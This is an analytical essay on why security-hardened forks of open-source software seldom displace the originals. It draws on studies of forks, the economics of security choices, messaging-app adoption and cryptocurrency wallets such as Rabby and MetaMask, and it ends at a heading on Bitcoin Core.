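# Why security-hardened forks of popular open-source software rarely win users

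## What a hardened fork is and how its success can be measured

A hardened fork is a version of an open-source program that people other than its original developers have changed to make it harder to attack, usually at some cost in features or convenience. Hardened forks exist for operating systems, phones, web browsers and cryptocurrency wallets, and since early 2026 for AI agents, the programs that let a language model run commands or send messages on a user's behalf. Few have drawn many users away from the original program. Whether that needs a special explanation depends on how forks of any kind usually fare. This is hard to find out, partly because nobody counts the users of free software well.

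### Copying a program and keeping up with it

Open-source licences allow anyone to read the source code, change it and distribute the result. Anyone may therefore start a rival version, called a fork, without asking permission. *A Comprehensive Study of Software Forks* (Robles and González-Barahona, 2012) traces the term to the Unix system call fork(), which a running process uses to make a copy of itself, after which the two run separately. The project that supplied the code is called the original, or upstream.

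A fork's developers can copy a project in seconds, but they then have to keep up with it for years, because the original's developers go on fixing bugs and adding features, recording each change as a commit. The fork's developers can copy over the individual commits they want, or they can rebase, which means re-applying their own changes on top of the original's newest version. Where both sides have altered the same lines, somebody has to reconcile them by hand, so the work grows with the size of the fork's own changes and the speed at which the original changes.

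A fork needs to take in the original's security fixes quickly, because a published fix also shows attackers where the hole was. The time between the original's fix and its arrival with the fork's users is the patch lag, and a known flaw that stays open in the meantime is a one-day vulnerability. Lefeuvre, Reux and colleagues (2025), in *Did You Forkget It?*, traced known flaws through an archive of public code and found 2.2 million forks that might have inherited one. They also audited by hand 195 pairings of a fork with a flaw, all from popular projects. In 135 of them a high-severity flaw was still open, though only nine maintainers had confirmed theirs. One example is PANDA, a program-analysis tool that began as a copy of the machine emulator QEMU and has rarely taken in QEMU's changes in over a decade. It still contained a flaw that QEMU's developers had fixed long before.

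Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, tracked 33,767 commits from when they were written, through acceptance by the original project, to adoption by the last fork that took them. The median time was about three days, but one in ten took more than fifty. Waiting for forks to pull in the change accounted for 72.9% of the delay.

### What hardening changes

Hardening gives attackers fewer ways into a program or makes a break-in less valuable to them. The bluntest method is to remove features, which eliminates any vulnerabilities in them but also takes them away from users who want them. Isolation keeps the features and limits what each part of the program can reach. A well-known example is privilege separation in OpenSSH, a program for logging in to remote machines. OpenBSD, a security-focused operating system that split off from NetBSD, says in its list of its own innovations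 that Niels Provos and Markus Friedl first implemented the technique there in March 2002. The part of OpenSSH that communicates with strangers on the network runs with almost no rights, and a small second process does the few jobs that need full rights, so a bug in the exposed part no longer gives an attacker control of the whole machine.

Tightening defaults may need hardly any new code. The developers ship the program with its risky options off and leave users to turn them on. This often irritates users, because something seems to have stopped working.

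Hardened variants often advertise both security and privacy. Security concerns what an attacker can make a program do against its user's wishes, while privacy concerns what the program and its maker collect in normal operation. A browser that reports every visited address to its maker may be very hard to break into. A fork that removes the reporting but delivers security fixes two weeks late is more private but less secure, and its users may well believe it is better in both respects.

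### Four things that people call forks

A *hard fork* separates permanently from the original project. Robles and González-Barahona require it to have a new name, a copy of the code, separate infrastructure such as a website and mailing lists, and a developer community that doesn't overlap with the original's. OpenBSD and PANDA are hard forks.

A *soft fork* keeps importing the original project's changes, by rebasing or by picking commits. HardenedBSD, a hardened version of the FreeBSD operating system, is a soft fork. In HardenedBSD's *August / September 2026 Status Report* (2026), the developer planned to bring over some recent FreeBSD "commits that smell like security". Picking commits this way means reading another project's changes and guessing which ones matter.

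A *rewrite* does the same job with new code, so it inherits neither the original's bugs nor its later fixes. Wikipedia listed the multimedia program Gereqi as a fork of the music player Amarok, but Robles and González-Barahona excluded it from their sample because its author wrote it in a different programming language and used none of Amarok's code.

A *repackaged distribution* leaves the original code nearly unchanged but changes the settings and build options, and may add a sandbox that limits which files and network addresses the program can reach. "Hardened variant" is a useful term for all four when their selling point is safety.

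On GitHub, the largest site for hosting open-source code, "fork" also has a looser meaning. The site's fork button makes a personal copy of a project, which most people use to prepare a change and offer it back. *How Has Forking Changed in the Last 20 Years?* (Zhou, Vasilescu and Kästner, 2020) calls these copies social forks. Because raw fork counts include them, the counts don't show how many rivals a project has.

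### How forks fare in general

Robles and González-Barahona drew their sample from Wikipedia. In August 2011 they went through some 1,500 pages that a search for "software fork" had returned, and after discarding renamed projects, rewrites and the like they kept 220 forks. For each they looked up the date, the stated reason and the fate, and they counted a project as discontinued if it had shown no activity since mid-2010. The outcomes cover 218 forks:

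| What happened | Forks |
|---|---|
| Original and fork both continue | 95 |
| Original discontinued; the fork began because the original was failing | 44 |
| Original discontinued; the fork began for another reason | 21 |
| Fork discontinued | 30 |
| Both discontinued | 19 |
| Fork merged back into the original | 7 |
| Other | 2 |

These numbers seem to overstate how well forks do, partly because the sample comes from Wikipedia, which rarely mentions a fork that vanished in its first month. They also include 44 revivals, where the fork took over from a project whose developers were leaving or had left. Without the revivals, 21 of 174 forks outlived their original, about one in eight. That is the fairer comparison for hardened forks, because the original is usually still active and often better staffed.

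The same study sorted the forks by motive. Technical disagreement, mostly over new features, accounts for 60, revival for 44, the wish for more community-driven development for 29, legal issues for 24, commercial strategy for 20, quarrels among developers for 16 and experiments for 5. No reason was found for the other 22. Security is not one of the categories, so the study gives no count of forks made for security, and any such forks fall under other headings. OpenBSD is listed under quarrels. Three forks appear under "security" in a different list, but that list sorts programs by purpose. *Research script* (2012) contains the log behind the classification, so a reader could sort the forks again.

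Zhou and colleagues worked at a much larger scale, with GitHub's 47 million forks as of June 2019. They first picked out candidates by signs such as a changed name, at least 100 commits of the fork's own or more than a year of activity, and then filtered out course work, dormant copies and anything with fewer than three stars, GitHub's marks of approval. That left 15,306 hard forks, and a manual check of 300 suggested that about 95% of them were genuine. In 8.8% of cases fork and original both stayed active for an extended period. In 47.6% the fork outlasted the original, and in 43.6% the fork ran out of steam. The contrast with the 95 pairs of survivors in the Wikipedia sample comes largely, I would guess, from the

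 samples, since a mention in Wikipedia is a far higher bar than three stars. Their 18 interviews with maintainers turned up abandoned projects, disputes over governance and diverging technical goals as motives, and again no heading for security.

Forks rarely become popular, even when the original project has failed. *Why Modern Open Source Projects Fail* (Coelho and Valente, 2017) identified 104 failed projects among GitHub's 5,000 most-starred, using a survey of their developers and the projects' own notices. The median failed project had 400 forks, but for three quarters of the projects, even the most popular fork had 13 stars or fewer. Two forks did well: a rewritten audio player with 1,080 stars, and a programming tool for Android with 6,178, which Google had taken over. The study does not cover why people made the forks.

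*Variant Forks* (Businge, Zerouali and colleagues, 2022) comes closest to counting how often security motivates a fork. The researchers wrote to 762 maintainers of forks developed alongside a still-active original, and 105 answered. They named 145 motives, of which 84 were technical, 34 concerned governance, 3 were legal and 24 were something else. Nineteen of the technical answers mentioned bug fixes or security fixes, which were counted together, so security accounts for at most about 19 and probably far fewer. Because the survey reached only forks that had survived, it can't show whether security-focused forks die sooner.

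Forks that follow a licence change differ from hardened forks in why users switch. Foster (2024), in *The New Dynamics of Open Source*, counted about 18 projects that companies had moved to more restrictive licences since 2018, and found only a handful of lasting forks, among them Valkey and OpenTofu. Licence changes, not security concerns, prompted the forks in her three case studies. These changes forced organisations that depended on the software to choose, often at short notice, between accepting the new terms and finding a new supplier. To adopt a hardened fork, users have to leave a program that still works and whose terms have not changed.

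No study shows that hardened forks do worse than other forks, and they may simply fail about as often. The GitHub studies also miss some copies of the Linux kernel, which has a long history of hardening. *Forking Without Clicking* (2020) points out that several full copies of the kernel on GitHub are not listed as forks, because kernel developers copy the code without using the site's fork button.

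### Counting users

Most of these figures show only whether developers were still committing code. A single developer can keep a fork active when almost nobody uses it, so the number of users has to be measured separately, and each of the usual measures has its own errors.

Update-server counts come closest to measuring how many people use a fork. Many programs regularly contact a server to check for a new version, and the operator counts the devices that connect. The count misses copies that a Linux distribution updates through its own servers, copies whose owners have turned off the check, and copies that people built themselves. Users who care about security are probably overrepresented in all three groups. A project that chooses not to give each device an identifier must estimate the count from network addresses, but a whole office may share one address, and a single phone may use several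 in a day.

Download totals count downloads rather than users, so someone who installs every monthly release is counted twelve times a year. A fork with frequent releases will therefore look more popular than one with the same number of users but fewer releases. Automated build machines may also download the same file repeatedly, while preinstalled copies aren't counted at all.

Web traffic can measure the use of browsers and operating systems, because each visit includes a string that identifies them. Some forks send the original's string so that websites don't turn their users away or single them out. Traffic statistics then count those visits as the original's, so the fork's measured share is near zero however many people use it.

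Stars are the easiest figure to find but the weakest measure of a fork's success. Any GitHub account can give a project one star for free, and *How Reliable Are FOSS Popularity Metrics?*, a 2025 paper on free and open-source software, lists stars among the metrics that each user can increase only once.

 

That limit does little to prevent fake stars when people can buy accounts. *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub* (He, Kapravelos and colleagues, 2024) reports 6.0 million suspected fake stars and 18,617 projects with fake-star campaigns, based on GitHub records from July 2019 to December 2024. The study looked for accounts that starred one project and then went inactive, and for groups of accounts that starred the same projects within short windows. Most of the fake stars promoted short-lived malware, and much of the rest went to AI, blockchain and tool projects. They increased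 real attention for less than two months. Earlier research cited in the paper found only a weak link between genuine stars and downloads or installations, and many people approve of a safer program without running it. Stars may therefore overstate how many people use hardened forks, while traffic and update counts miss some users.

The same weakness reaches back into the fork studies, several of which use a minimum number of stars to decide which forks to include.

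### Three kinds of success

A fork succeeds most clearly when it displaces the original. In 2004 the developers of XFree86, which drew the graphical desktop on most Linux machines, adopted a licence that conflicted with the one used by much other free software. Most developers and users moved to a fork, X.Org, and the XFree86 core team soon disbanded. Showing displacement requires the same measure of use for both programs over the same period, and such data is rarely available.

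A fork can also succeed by holding a lasting niche, as OpenBSD has done since the 1990s. For such a fork, years of maintenance and quick delivery of fixes are better evidence of success than the number of users. Both matter, because a hardened fork that survives but delivers fixes late has failed its few users.

The third kind of success is changing the original project, which a fork can do even if it doesn't survive. Linux developers once maintained their own fork of the GNU C library, which most programs use to communicate with the operating system. Zhou and colleagues recount that the GNU maintainers improved their version to win users back, and the fork ended. The fork lost its users, but Linux users got a better library as a result.

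This kind of influence is hard to trace. Zhu and colleagues could follow code that forks offered to the original project through GitHub, but not ideas that the original's developers implemented themselves. They identified 3,820 active forks among 5.8 million copies of 2,000 popular projects, and found that the median fork had offered back only about 7% of its own commits. Maintainers accepted 90% of the offers they received, and only 17.3% of the 5,000 rejections examined involved a technical objection. Zhu and colleagues concede that much of the unoffered work suits only the fork, but some of it would probably be useful to the original.

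Five explanations for the rarity of displacement recur in the history of hardened variants, and more than one may hold in a given case:

1. Users do not choose software on security, because they can seldom see it and they notice features at once.
2. Compatibility holds users to the original, since their apps, files, add-ons and habits fit it and some services refuse anything else.
3. Small teams cannot keep pace with a large original, so their patch lag grows until the hardened version is no longer the safer one.
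4. The original absorbs the fork's best improvements, and with them the reason to switch.
5. Someone other than the user makes the choice, such as a phone maker, an employer or a distribution that sets the default.

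## The view that users do not choose software for its security

Someone who compares two browsers can tell within minutes which one loads pages faster or has better bookmarks, but may never learn which one is harder to break into, because nothing bad happens to most people who use either. Users who switch to a hardened variant therefore give up something they notice for protection they can't see. The best-known defenders of this view argue that ignoring security is often the sensible choice.

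### Why buyers do not pay for what they cannot check

The economic argument draws on Akerlof's *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970), which supposes that the owner of a used car knows whether it is good or a "lemon" but the buyer does not, so good and bad cars have to sell at the same price. *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), by the Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson, applies the idea to security products and illustrates it with simple numbers. If there are 100 good cars worth $3,000 each and 100 lemons worth $1,000 each, buyers who assume even chances will offer $2,000. No owner of a good car sells at that price, buyers soon notice, and the price drops to $1,000, at which only lemons are sold.

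Trade can even stop altogether. In Akerlof's formal model, the quality x of the cars is spread evenly between 0 and 2. An owner values a car at x and a buyer values it at 1.5x, so every car is worth more to a buyer than to its owner. At a price p, only owners who value their cars at less than p will sell. The average quality on offer is then p/2, which buyers value at 0.75p, less than the price. Because this happens at every price, no cars are sold.

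Anderson used the model to explain why "the bad products tend to drive out the good" even in fairly competitive markets for security products. A company that spends money on protection its customers can't verify has higher costs than its rivals and gains nothing in return. Anderson added that software markets reward early entrants, which makes it rational to "ship it on Tuesday and get it right by version 3".

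Hardened forks are usually free, so they have no price that could fall. Their users instead give up features and spend extra effort, and the argument is that they won't do much of either for a benefit they have to take on trust. Publishing the source code helps only those who can read it. The analogy is also weaker because the collapse of the used-car market depends on sellers knowing more than buyers. Akerlof noted that trade continues when both sides have the same estimate of each car's quality, and a fork's developers often don't know how many security holes remain in it. They do know how quickly they deliver fixes and which protections they have turned on, so the lemons argument applies best to facts of that kind.

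An outsider who can tell good products from bad could vouch for the good ones, and Akerlof thought that merchants with this skill could profit from it. In security, evaluation schemes took on this role, but Anderson thought their incentives had gone wrong. Under the Orange Book, an American government standard, the government evaluated products that it would itself rely on. Under the later Common Criteria, the vendor pays a commercial laboratory and can choose the most lenient one. A volunteer fork is at a further disadvantage because it has no sales revenue to pay a laboratory.

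If the lemons argument is right, buyers should respond once they can see security. *Security Update Labels* (2019) describes a test with German consumers and internet-connected household devices. The researchers used conjoint analysis, in which people choose between invented products with varying attributes, here including a label that guaranteed security updates. They concluded that mandatory labels could strongly influence people's choices, but warned that the method can't put an exact price on a label. The choices were hypothetical, and people saw the label as they chose, whereas download pages rarely show one.

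### Security as a secondary goal

Even when protection is free, people have to use it, and they usually sit down at a computer to do something else. Whitten and Tygar (1999) wrote in *Why Johnny Can't Encrypt*, "Security is usually a secondary goal." People want to send email or download software, they wrote, and want security in place while they do so. They can easily put off learning about it or assume that it is working.

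"Why Johnny Can't Encrypt" (1999) reports a usability test of PGP 5.0, a program for encrypting and signing email that had an attractive interface by the standards of the time. The twelve participants were experienced email users, but none could explain public-key cryptography, in which each person has a public key that others use to encrypt messages to them and a private key that decrypts those messages. Each participant played a volunteer in a political campaign and had 90 minutes to send the candidate's secret itinerary, signed and encrypted, to five colleagues.

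Four of the twelve participants succeeded. Three accidentally sent the itinerary unencrypted. Two of them noticed at once, but the third seemed to believe that the program had encrypted it automatically. Seven participants encrypted messages with only their own public key, so their colleagues could not read them. One generated a separate key pair for each colleague, which was useless.

A laboratory test of twelve people can't show how common such failures are. It also didn't test whether people care about security, since the participants had been told to encrypt. The researchers assumed from the start that security comes second. They found that most participants failed, despite having a reason to try and an hour and a half to do it. Someone with a weaker reason would give up sooner. The problem also persisted after PGP 5.0. Researchers repeated the exercise in 2015 with pairs of people using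 Mailvelope, a newer PGP tool that works inside webmail, and BuzzFeed News reported that only one of the nine pairs that failed had managed to exchange public keys. One participant said that in real life, "After five minutes, I would have just given up and called."

The tighter defaults of a hardened variant can exhaust users' patience in the same way.

### What a minute a day costs

In *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities* (2009), Microsoft researcher Cormac Herley examined whether users who reject security advice are making a mistake. He compared the time the advice takes with the harm it could prevent. His main example was phishing, in which a fake website tricks people into typing their passwords. Experts told users to read web addresses carefully.

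Herley valued the time of 180 million American adults online at $14.50 an hour, twice the minimum wage of $7.25. An hour from each of them is then worth $2.6 billion, so advice on avoiding phishing that took each of them a minute a day to follow would cost $15.9 billion a year. He put direct phishing losses at $60 million a year, or 33 cents per user. The advice would cost about 265 times as much as the thefts it was meant to prevent.

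Herley's inputs are rougher than his result suggests. He used a round number for the population and a conventional figure for the wage. The $60 million comes from his own earlier work with Dinei Florêncio, and both of them thought the usual estimates of such losses were far too high. It also excludes victims' time, which Herley counted separately at ten hours for each of the 0.37% of users who fall victim in a year, adding about $96 million. Even with that included, the advice costs about 100 times as much as phishing. If the thefts were ten times larger and time were worth only the minimum wage, the advice would cost 13 times as much as the thefts.

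The minute a day matters most, and Herley assumed it. Thefts and clean-up together come to about 3.6 minutes per user per year, so the advice would break even only if it took less than 0.6 seconds a day. Nobody checks web addresses that fast. (Herley's own break-even figure, 0.36 seconds for advice that halves the risk, counts clean-up time alone and is too generous, since his formula assumes advice that removes the whole risk. Halving it gives 0.18 seconds.)

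Users themselves stood to lose even less, because banks covered most of the thefts. American rules limited a customer's liability to $50 if the customer reported the loss within two days, and several large banks promised to refund everything.

Herley thought it unfair to joke that, given a choice between security and dancing pigs, "users will pick dancing pigs every time", because "users are never offered security". Instead, they get long lists of advice that may or may not reduce a risk. A good hardened variant comes closer to offering security, since most of the effort comes once, when the user switches, and the protection then needs little attention. Herley's figures therefore have little direct bearing on forks, but his method still applies.

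### A rule for when to switch

Herley's test is that advice is worth following only if its cost is lower than the fall in the chance of harm multiplied by the size of the harm. For a change of program, the cost has two parts: the switching cost, which the user pays once, and the value of the lost features, which the user goes on paying. Switching makes sense if

**Δp × H × T > F × T + S**

where Δp is the fall in the yearly chance of a successful attack, H the harm from one attack, T the number of years the user will keep the program, F the yearly value of the lost features and S the switching cost. Two of these quantities need care. H includes only the harm that the user bears, and Δp is the fall that the user believes in, whatever the true one is.

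Suppose attackers succeed each year against two in every 100 users of the original and one in every 100 users of the fork. A successful attack costs $5,000 in stolen money and ten hours of clean-up, worth $145 at Herley's rate. Over three years the fork saves each user an average of about $154 (0.01 × $5,145 × 3). Switching to the fork takes four hours, worth $58, and losing features the user would have paid a dollar a month to keep adds $36, for a total cost of $94.

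| Situation | Saving the user counts | Cost | Switch? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user bears all the harm and believes the claim | $154 | $94 | Yes |
| The user gives the claim one chance in four of being true | $39 | $94 | No |
| The bank refunds the stolen money | $4 | $94 | No |
| The harm falls entirely on strangers | $0 | $94 | No |

The second row illustrates the lemons problem, because the fork is as safe as before but its user can't check that. In the third row, switching would still prevent $154 of harm at a cost of $94, but the user would pay the whole cost while the bank got nearly all the benefit. To win this user, the total burden of switching, including lost features, would have to be worth less than about 18 minutes of the user's time.

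The result in the first row depends on generous assumptions. At Herley's phishing rate of 0.37% a year, a fork that halved the risk would save its user only $29 over the three years, and even a user who bore the whole loss would be right to refuse it. A long patch lag would shrink the saving further or turn it negative.

Anderson cites the economist Hal Varian's example that people might spend $100 on anti-virus software to protect their own computers, but hardly $1 to stop attackers from using those computers against Amazon or Microsoft. *Information Security Economics* describes a comparison with air pollution, in which neither someone who connects an insecure computer to the internet nor someone who burns coal on an open fire bears the full cost of doing so.

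Changing who bears a loss can change who takes care to prevent it. Anderson had studied fraud at cash machines. In a dispute, an American bank had to prove the customer wrong, while in Britain, Norway and the Netherlands the customer had to prove the bank wrong. Banks in those three countries grew careless and suffered epidemics of fraud. American banks spent less on security and lost less, because they spent the money better. A bank that bears the loss can also decide which app its customers use, so the bank may choose the software instead of the user.

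### People who care and still do not switch

Critics of this view argue that people do want security but that something else stops them from choosing secure software. The most detailed evidence comes from messaging apps. In *Obstacles to the Adoption of Secure Communication Tools* (2017), Abu-Salma, Danilova and colleagues interviewed 60 people in Britain about the apps they used and had abandoned. Fifty said that the tools they used most were the ones most of their contacts used. Difficulty of use, which Whitten and Tygar had concentrated on, was not the main obstacle. Many iPhone owners thought Apple's iMessage was safer than WhatsApp but still used WhatsApp because they could reach everyone on it. Twenty people thought Telegram was safer than WhatsApp but pointed out that it had no voice calls.

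These people had noticed a difference in security and preferred the safer app, at least in the abstract, but a missing contact or feature outweighed that preference. This fits both the rule with a large F and the explanation that compatibility keeps users on the original, and interviews can't distinguish between the two.

Other answers support the lemons argument. Participants judged an app's security by the number of its users and the quality of its service, and 40 of them said good service suggested good security. When the interviewers showed them a scorecard of security properties from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, participants counted open source code, published documentation and outside audits as weaknesses, because they believed security requires secrecy. The evidence a hardened fork would naturally offer may put some users off. Most participants also thought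 no tool could stop a powerful attacker, so their estimate of Δp in the rule is near zero.

The sample leaned towards people with little to fear. The researchers recruited 60 people through University College London and partner organisations, 40 of them students, and deliberately left out groups such as activists and journalists. Attitudes may also have mattered less once the popular apps had encryption built in. WhatsApp had already encrypted the messages of about a billion people through an ordinary update. *Exploring User Mental Models of End-to-End Encrypted Communication Tools* (Abu-Salma, Redmiles and colleagues, 2018) suggested that the main problem might now be that people who had such tools still sent sensitive information by less secure means.

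Recent studies of what people will pay concern privacy more than security, but the same question arises in both. Zou's *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (2026) surveyed 1,999 American users of AI assistants. More than 80% said they were concerned about how companies used their conversations, but only 18% had ever paid for a plan with better privacy. About 60% didn't know whether their assistant's maker trained its models on what they typed. Choosing between hypothetical plans, respondents valued a guarantee that no human would read their conversations at $11.20 a month and a guarantee against training at $2.97. Price was the main reason for 38% of the choices, more than any other factor.

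Knowing the training policy predicted protective behaviour better than concern did. People who knew the policy used 0.34 more protective tools, such as temporary chats or deleted histories, while each extra point of concern on a five-point scale was associated with 0.17 more. Zou, who works at the company Profound, takes this as a sign that people lack information. The causation could also run the other way, since people who want to protect themselves have a reason to look up the policy.

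Cofone (2026), in *The Privacy Paradox Is a Misnomer*, reviews older experiments that seem to show people are indifferent to privacy. In one, people wanted more than five times as much money to let their information become public as they would pay to keep it private, while for other goods the ratio is about three. In another, shoppers bought from the cheaper of two stores even when it required more data, and showed no preference when the prices were equal. Cofone then ran an experiment to find out why people disclose information. People who disclose because they give in to temptation should value a way to bind themselves in advance, while those who disclose because they are unsure of the risks should value being able to change their minds later. Participants preferred being able to change their minds, which suggests that they disclose because they are unsure of the risks.

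*The Data-Dollars Tradeoff* (Erlei, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 610 people made choices with real money at stake. Participants could let an AI system use their data to pick them a better basket of goods, at the risk of a leak that would cost them money later. They could then bid for a label that guaranteed a system without leaks. The average bid was close to 15 coins, the most the label could be worth financially. Participants who had let the AI use their data bid 17.7 coins on average.

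Bids like these are hard to explain if people are simply indifferent to security. But 15 coins were worth only 30 cents, and Erlei and colleagues give reasons why real markets may differ. Their label was a perfect guarantee, and the loss was immediate and easy to calculate. A fork's developers can't offer that certainty, and the harm they guard against may come years later or never. Together with the evidence on update labels, the experiment suggests that many people would pay something for safety they could verify, and that the difficulty of verifying it is a bigger problem than a lack of interest.

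### Where safer variants should win

If this view is right, safer variants should do best where losses are large, visible and borne by the user. The four rival explanations do not predict this pattern. If compatibility decides whether users switch, a fork should win wherever it runs everything the original runs, however much is at stake. If forks fail because their teams are small, forks of programs that change slowly should do best. If they fail because the original absorbs their improvements, they should do best where the original's developers refuse those improvements. If someone other than the user chooses the software, a fork should win where a phone maker or an employer installs it.

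Some evidence supports the prediction on a small scale. In the experiment by Erlei and colleagues, people who learned that their data had leaked raised their bids for the label by about three coins, while those who had lost the same amount in a neutral lottery did not. People in real danger also seem to pay attention to security. Harry Halpin (2017), who had studied high-risk users, wrote in a mailing-list discussion of the messaging interviews that such users have a well-defined idea of the threats they face and notice when a contact's encryption keys change. He added that they often misread what the software is doing.

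High stakes don't necessarily favour the fork, however. A frightened user who can't judge security may go by size and reputation, as the messaging participants did, and the original usually has more of both. Zou found that 54% of people who knew of ChatGPT but didn't use it ranked it among their three most trusted assistants, compared with 41% for its smaller rival Claude. Among each assistant's own users, about three quarters ranked it in their top three. Large losses should therefore help a hardened variant most where users can see which program the victims were using.

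Cryptocurrency wallets come close to meeting these conditions, since stolen funds usually can't be recovered and the owner bears the loss. If people with large sums in a wallet still choose it for its features rather than its security, that is evidence against the view, at least in the form that says users ignore security because they have little to lose.

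## Crypto wallets: what users choose when the loss is their own

A cryptocurrency wallet stores the private keys that let an owner spend coins. The coins themselves are recorded on a blockchain, a public ledger that thousands of computers keep synchronized. When the owner approves a payment, the wallet signs it with a key, and the network checks the signature before accepting it. Most wallets derive all their keys from one secret, which the owner writes down as a recovery phrase of 12 or 24 words. Anyone who learns the phrase can rebuild the wallet on another machine and spend all the coins it controls.

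A transaction that a thief signs with a stolen key is as valid as one signed by the owner. Unlike most of the phishing victims Herley discussed, the owner has no bank to cover the loss. Nobody can reverse the payment, so the victim can only hope that the police or an exchange will recover the money. If people neglect security because somebody else pays for the failure, we would expect wallet owners not to neglect it.

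### What thieves take from personal wallets

Most of the figures come from Chainalysis, a company that traces payments on blockchains. Chainalysis counted 158,000 thefts from personal wallets in 2025, with at least 80,000 victims and losses of $713 million, according to The Block's *Crypto hacks hit $3.4 billion in 2025, attacks on individual wallets rise*. That is about three times as many thefts as in 2022, according to Fortune (2025). Losses had fallen from $1.5 billion in 2024, so thieves were taking smaller sums from more people. Personal wallets accounted for 7.3% of all stolen cryptocurrency in 2022 and 44% in 2024. Based on the 2025 totals, the share fell to about 21%, partly because thieves took $1.4 billion from a single exchange, Bybit, that February.

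Losses averaged about $4,500 per incident and at most $8,900 per victim, though a few very large thefts probably raise both averages. Chainalysis separately counts scams, in which victims send the money themselves, and these cost far more.

The tracing firm Global Ledger recorded 224 hacks of all kinds in the first half of 2026, with $1.32 billion in losses. Three incidents made up 63.9% of the losses, including one it lists as "Trezor Value Wallet", after a brand of hardware wallet. Better wallet software gives little protection against violent attacks on holders. These took more than $30 million in the same half-year, according to The Block's *More than $30 million stolen in violent crypto attacks in 2026*, and 52% of them were kidnappings.

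### MetaMask and Rabby

MetaMask is a browser extension and phone app for signing transactions that websites request on Ethereum, the main blockchain for financial services that run without a bank. DeBank makes Rabby, an open-source extension that does the same job, and advertises it as easier to use and more secure.

Rabby is partly derived from MetaMask. Its developers write in the README that it "uses (or forks)" work the MetaMask team has contributed to wallet software in general, but they also describe their own architecture, with separate scripts for handling keys, talking to websites and drawing the windows. Rabby is therefore closer to a rewrite with borrowed parts than to a soft fork, and its developers don't have to rebase on every new MetaMask release.

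Rabby's main protection works when the wallet asks the user to sign a transaction. A website prepares the transaction, which often calls a smart contract, a program stored on the blockchain. Few users could work out from the request what that program will do. According to IQ.wiki's *Rabby Wallet*, Rabby runs the unsigned transaction on a temporary copy of the blockchain, then lists in readable form which assets would leave the wallet and which would arrive. A separate scan looks for known signs of risk. Nothing changes on the real blockchain unless the user signs.

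The preview runs the transaction on a copy of the blockchain, so the actual outcome may differ if the blockchain's state changes before the network processes the transaction. A request for standing permission to move the user's tokens later doesn't change any balance immediately. The preview's list of incoming and outgoing assets therefore looks harmless, and the risk scan has to catch the problem.

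Simulation partly solves the lemons problem, because users see this protection working every time they sign. Unlike users of most hardened variants, Rabby's users also give up nothing for it. Even so, it is unclear whether security attracts them. In May 2024 Rabby's Chrome Web Store listing put its "smooth multi-chain experience" ahead of its protections. One reviewer, who called it a big jump from MetaMask, liked seeing all their assets at once, though a single review is weak evidence.

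MetaMask gained its users before it had comparable warnings. CryptoSlate's *MetaMask surpasses 10 million MAUs* (2021) reports 545,080 monthly active users in July 2020 and 10,354,279 in August 2021. Consensys (2021), the company that makes MetaMask, said this growth had closely tracked that of Ethereum, where the assets committed to financial services had risen from $2 billion in 2019 to over $80 billion. People needed a wallet to use those services, and MetaMask was the one the websites prompted them to use. The only similar indication of Rabby's size is the 360 ratings its listing had collected by May 2024. Market shares can't be calculated from these figures because ratings don't measure the number of users and the figures are nearly three years apart.

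MetaMask's makers also changed the terms for forking it. Until August 2020 the code was under the MIT licence, which lets people reuse it with very few conditions. According to The Block's *Popular Ethereum wallet MetaMask adopts new software license* (2020), the new licence barred commercial users with more than 10,000 monthly active users from using the code for free. Jacob Cantele, MetaMask's head of product, gave the browser maker Brave as an example of the competitors it was aimed at, and said MetaMask had to compete with browsers "pushing their own forks".

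Ten thousand users were 1.8% of MetaMask's total in July 2020 and 0.1% thirteen months later, so a commercial fork could either stay small or negotiate with the company it was competing against. Developers could still fork the older code under the old licence, but such a fork would get none of MetaMask's later fixes. In the GitHub discussion *Replace metamask link/logo*, one developer objected to losing the right to fork key infrastructure. MetaMask staff replied that nothing had changed for end users and that most competing wallets were wholly proprietary.

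Few of the forks that the licence threatened seem to have been made for security. In *Blockchain-Oriented Software Variant Forks*, Rocha and Businge (2022) examined six forks of MetaMask. Four were made to support another blockchain, one was made to improve usability, and one had no stated reason. Across ten cryptocurrency projects, they studied 86 forks and found that 56 supported a different blockchain. They recorded security as the motive for none of the 86. They took the reasons from project descriptions and README files, so they would have missed any motive that developers didn't write down there.

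MetaMask later added protections like those Rabby had promoted. In late 2023 it began offering warnings from the security company Blockaid, and in early 2024 it turned them on by default. It also began showing estimated balance changes before users signed. These changes gave MetaMask users who wanted a warning before a bad transaction much less reason to leave.

### A safer copy looks like a fake one

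Anyone can copy an open-source wallet, and a thief's copy may look exactly like the original. Honest and malicious forks both present users with an unfamiliar name, a familiar screen, and a claim to be safer. Switching wallets also commonly means typing in the recovery phrase, which security advice tells people never to share.

Rabby's developers ran into a milder version of the problem. A website detects a wallet extension through an object named "Ethereum" that the extension places in the page. Many sites treat any such object as MetaMask and show a "connect to MetaMask" button, even when the installed wallet is Rabby. The developers asked sites to show both names. Until a site does, Rabby's users have to get used to clicking one name and seeing another, which would normally be a reason to stop.

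The rule for when to switch can be used to estimate how much suspicion of a fork is reasonable. Suppose that thieves rob 0.8% of wallet owners each year, which is the rate if the 80,000 victims of 2025 came from ten million owners, and that each victim loses everything in the wallet. A fork that halves the risk saves its user on average 0.4% of the balance a year, or 1.2% over three years. A malicious copy takes the whole balance, so the gain disappears if the chance that the download is a fake exceeds 1.2%, about one in 83, even before counting the effort of switching. Ten million is roughly MetaMask's own count of its users from 2021. The number of people with any kind of wallet must be larger, so the true rate of theft and the tolerable chance of a fake are probably both lower.

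Users can reduce this risk by creating a new wallet in the new program and moving a small sum first, though a thief could wait until the rest arrives before stealing anything.

Documented fake-wallet campaigns have taken modest sums compared with the total stolen. In August 2025 the company Koi Security reported 150 malicious Firefox extensions that posed as well-known wallets and had stolen more than $1 million. In 2024 another company, Check Point, described a fake Google Play app that posed as a tool for linking wallets to websites. It had over 10,000 downloads and had stolen about $70,000 from more than 150 victims. Impersonation scams as a whole are a much wider category. Citing Chainalysis, the news site The Daily Hodl (2026) reports that they rose by more than 1,400% in a year, while the average amount stolen per scam of any kind rose from $782 to $2,764.

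Thieves mostly imitate well-known wallets, so looking for the biggest name does not protect a new user. Someone who already has the original installed is safer, because keeping it requires no new download that could be fake. The wallets' existing users therefore have the most to lose from choosing a bad fork, and a sensible reason not to switch.

### Bitcoin Core and Bitcoin Knots

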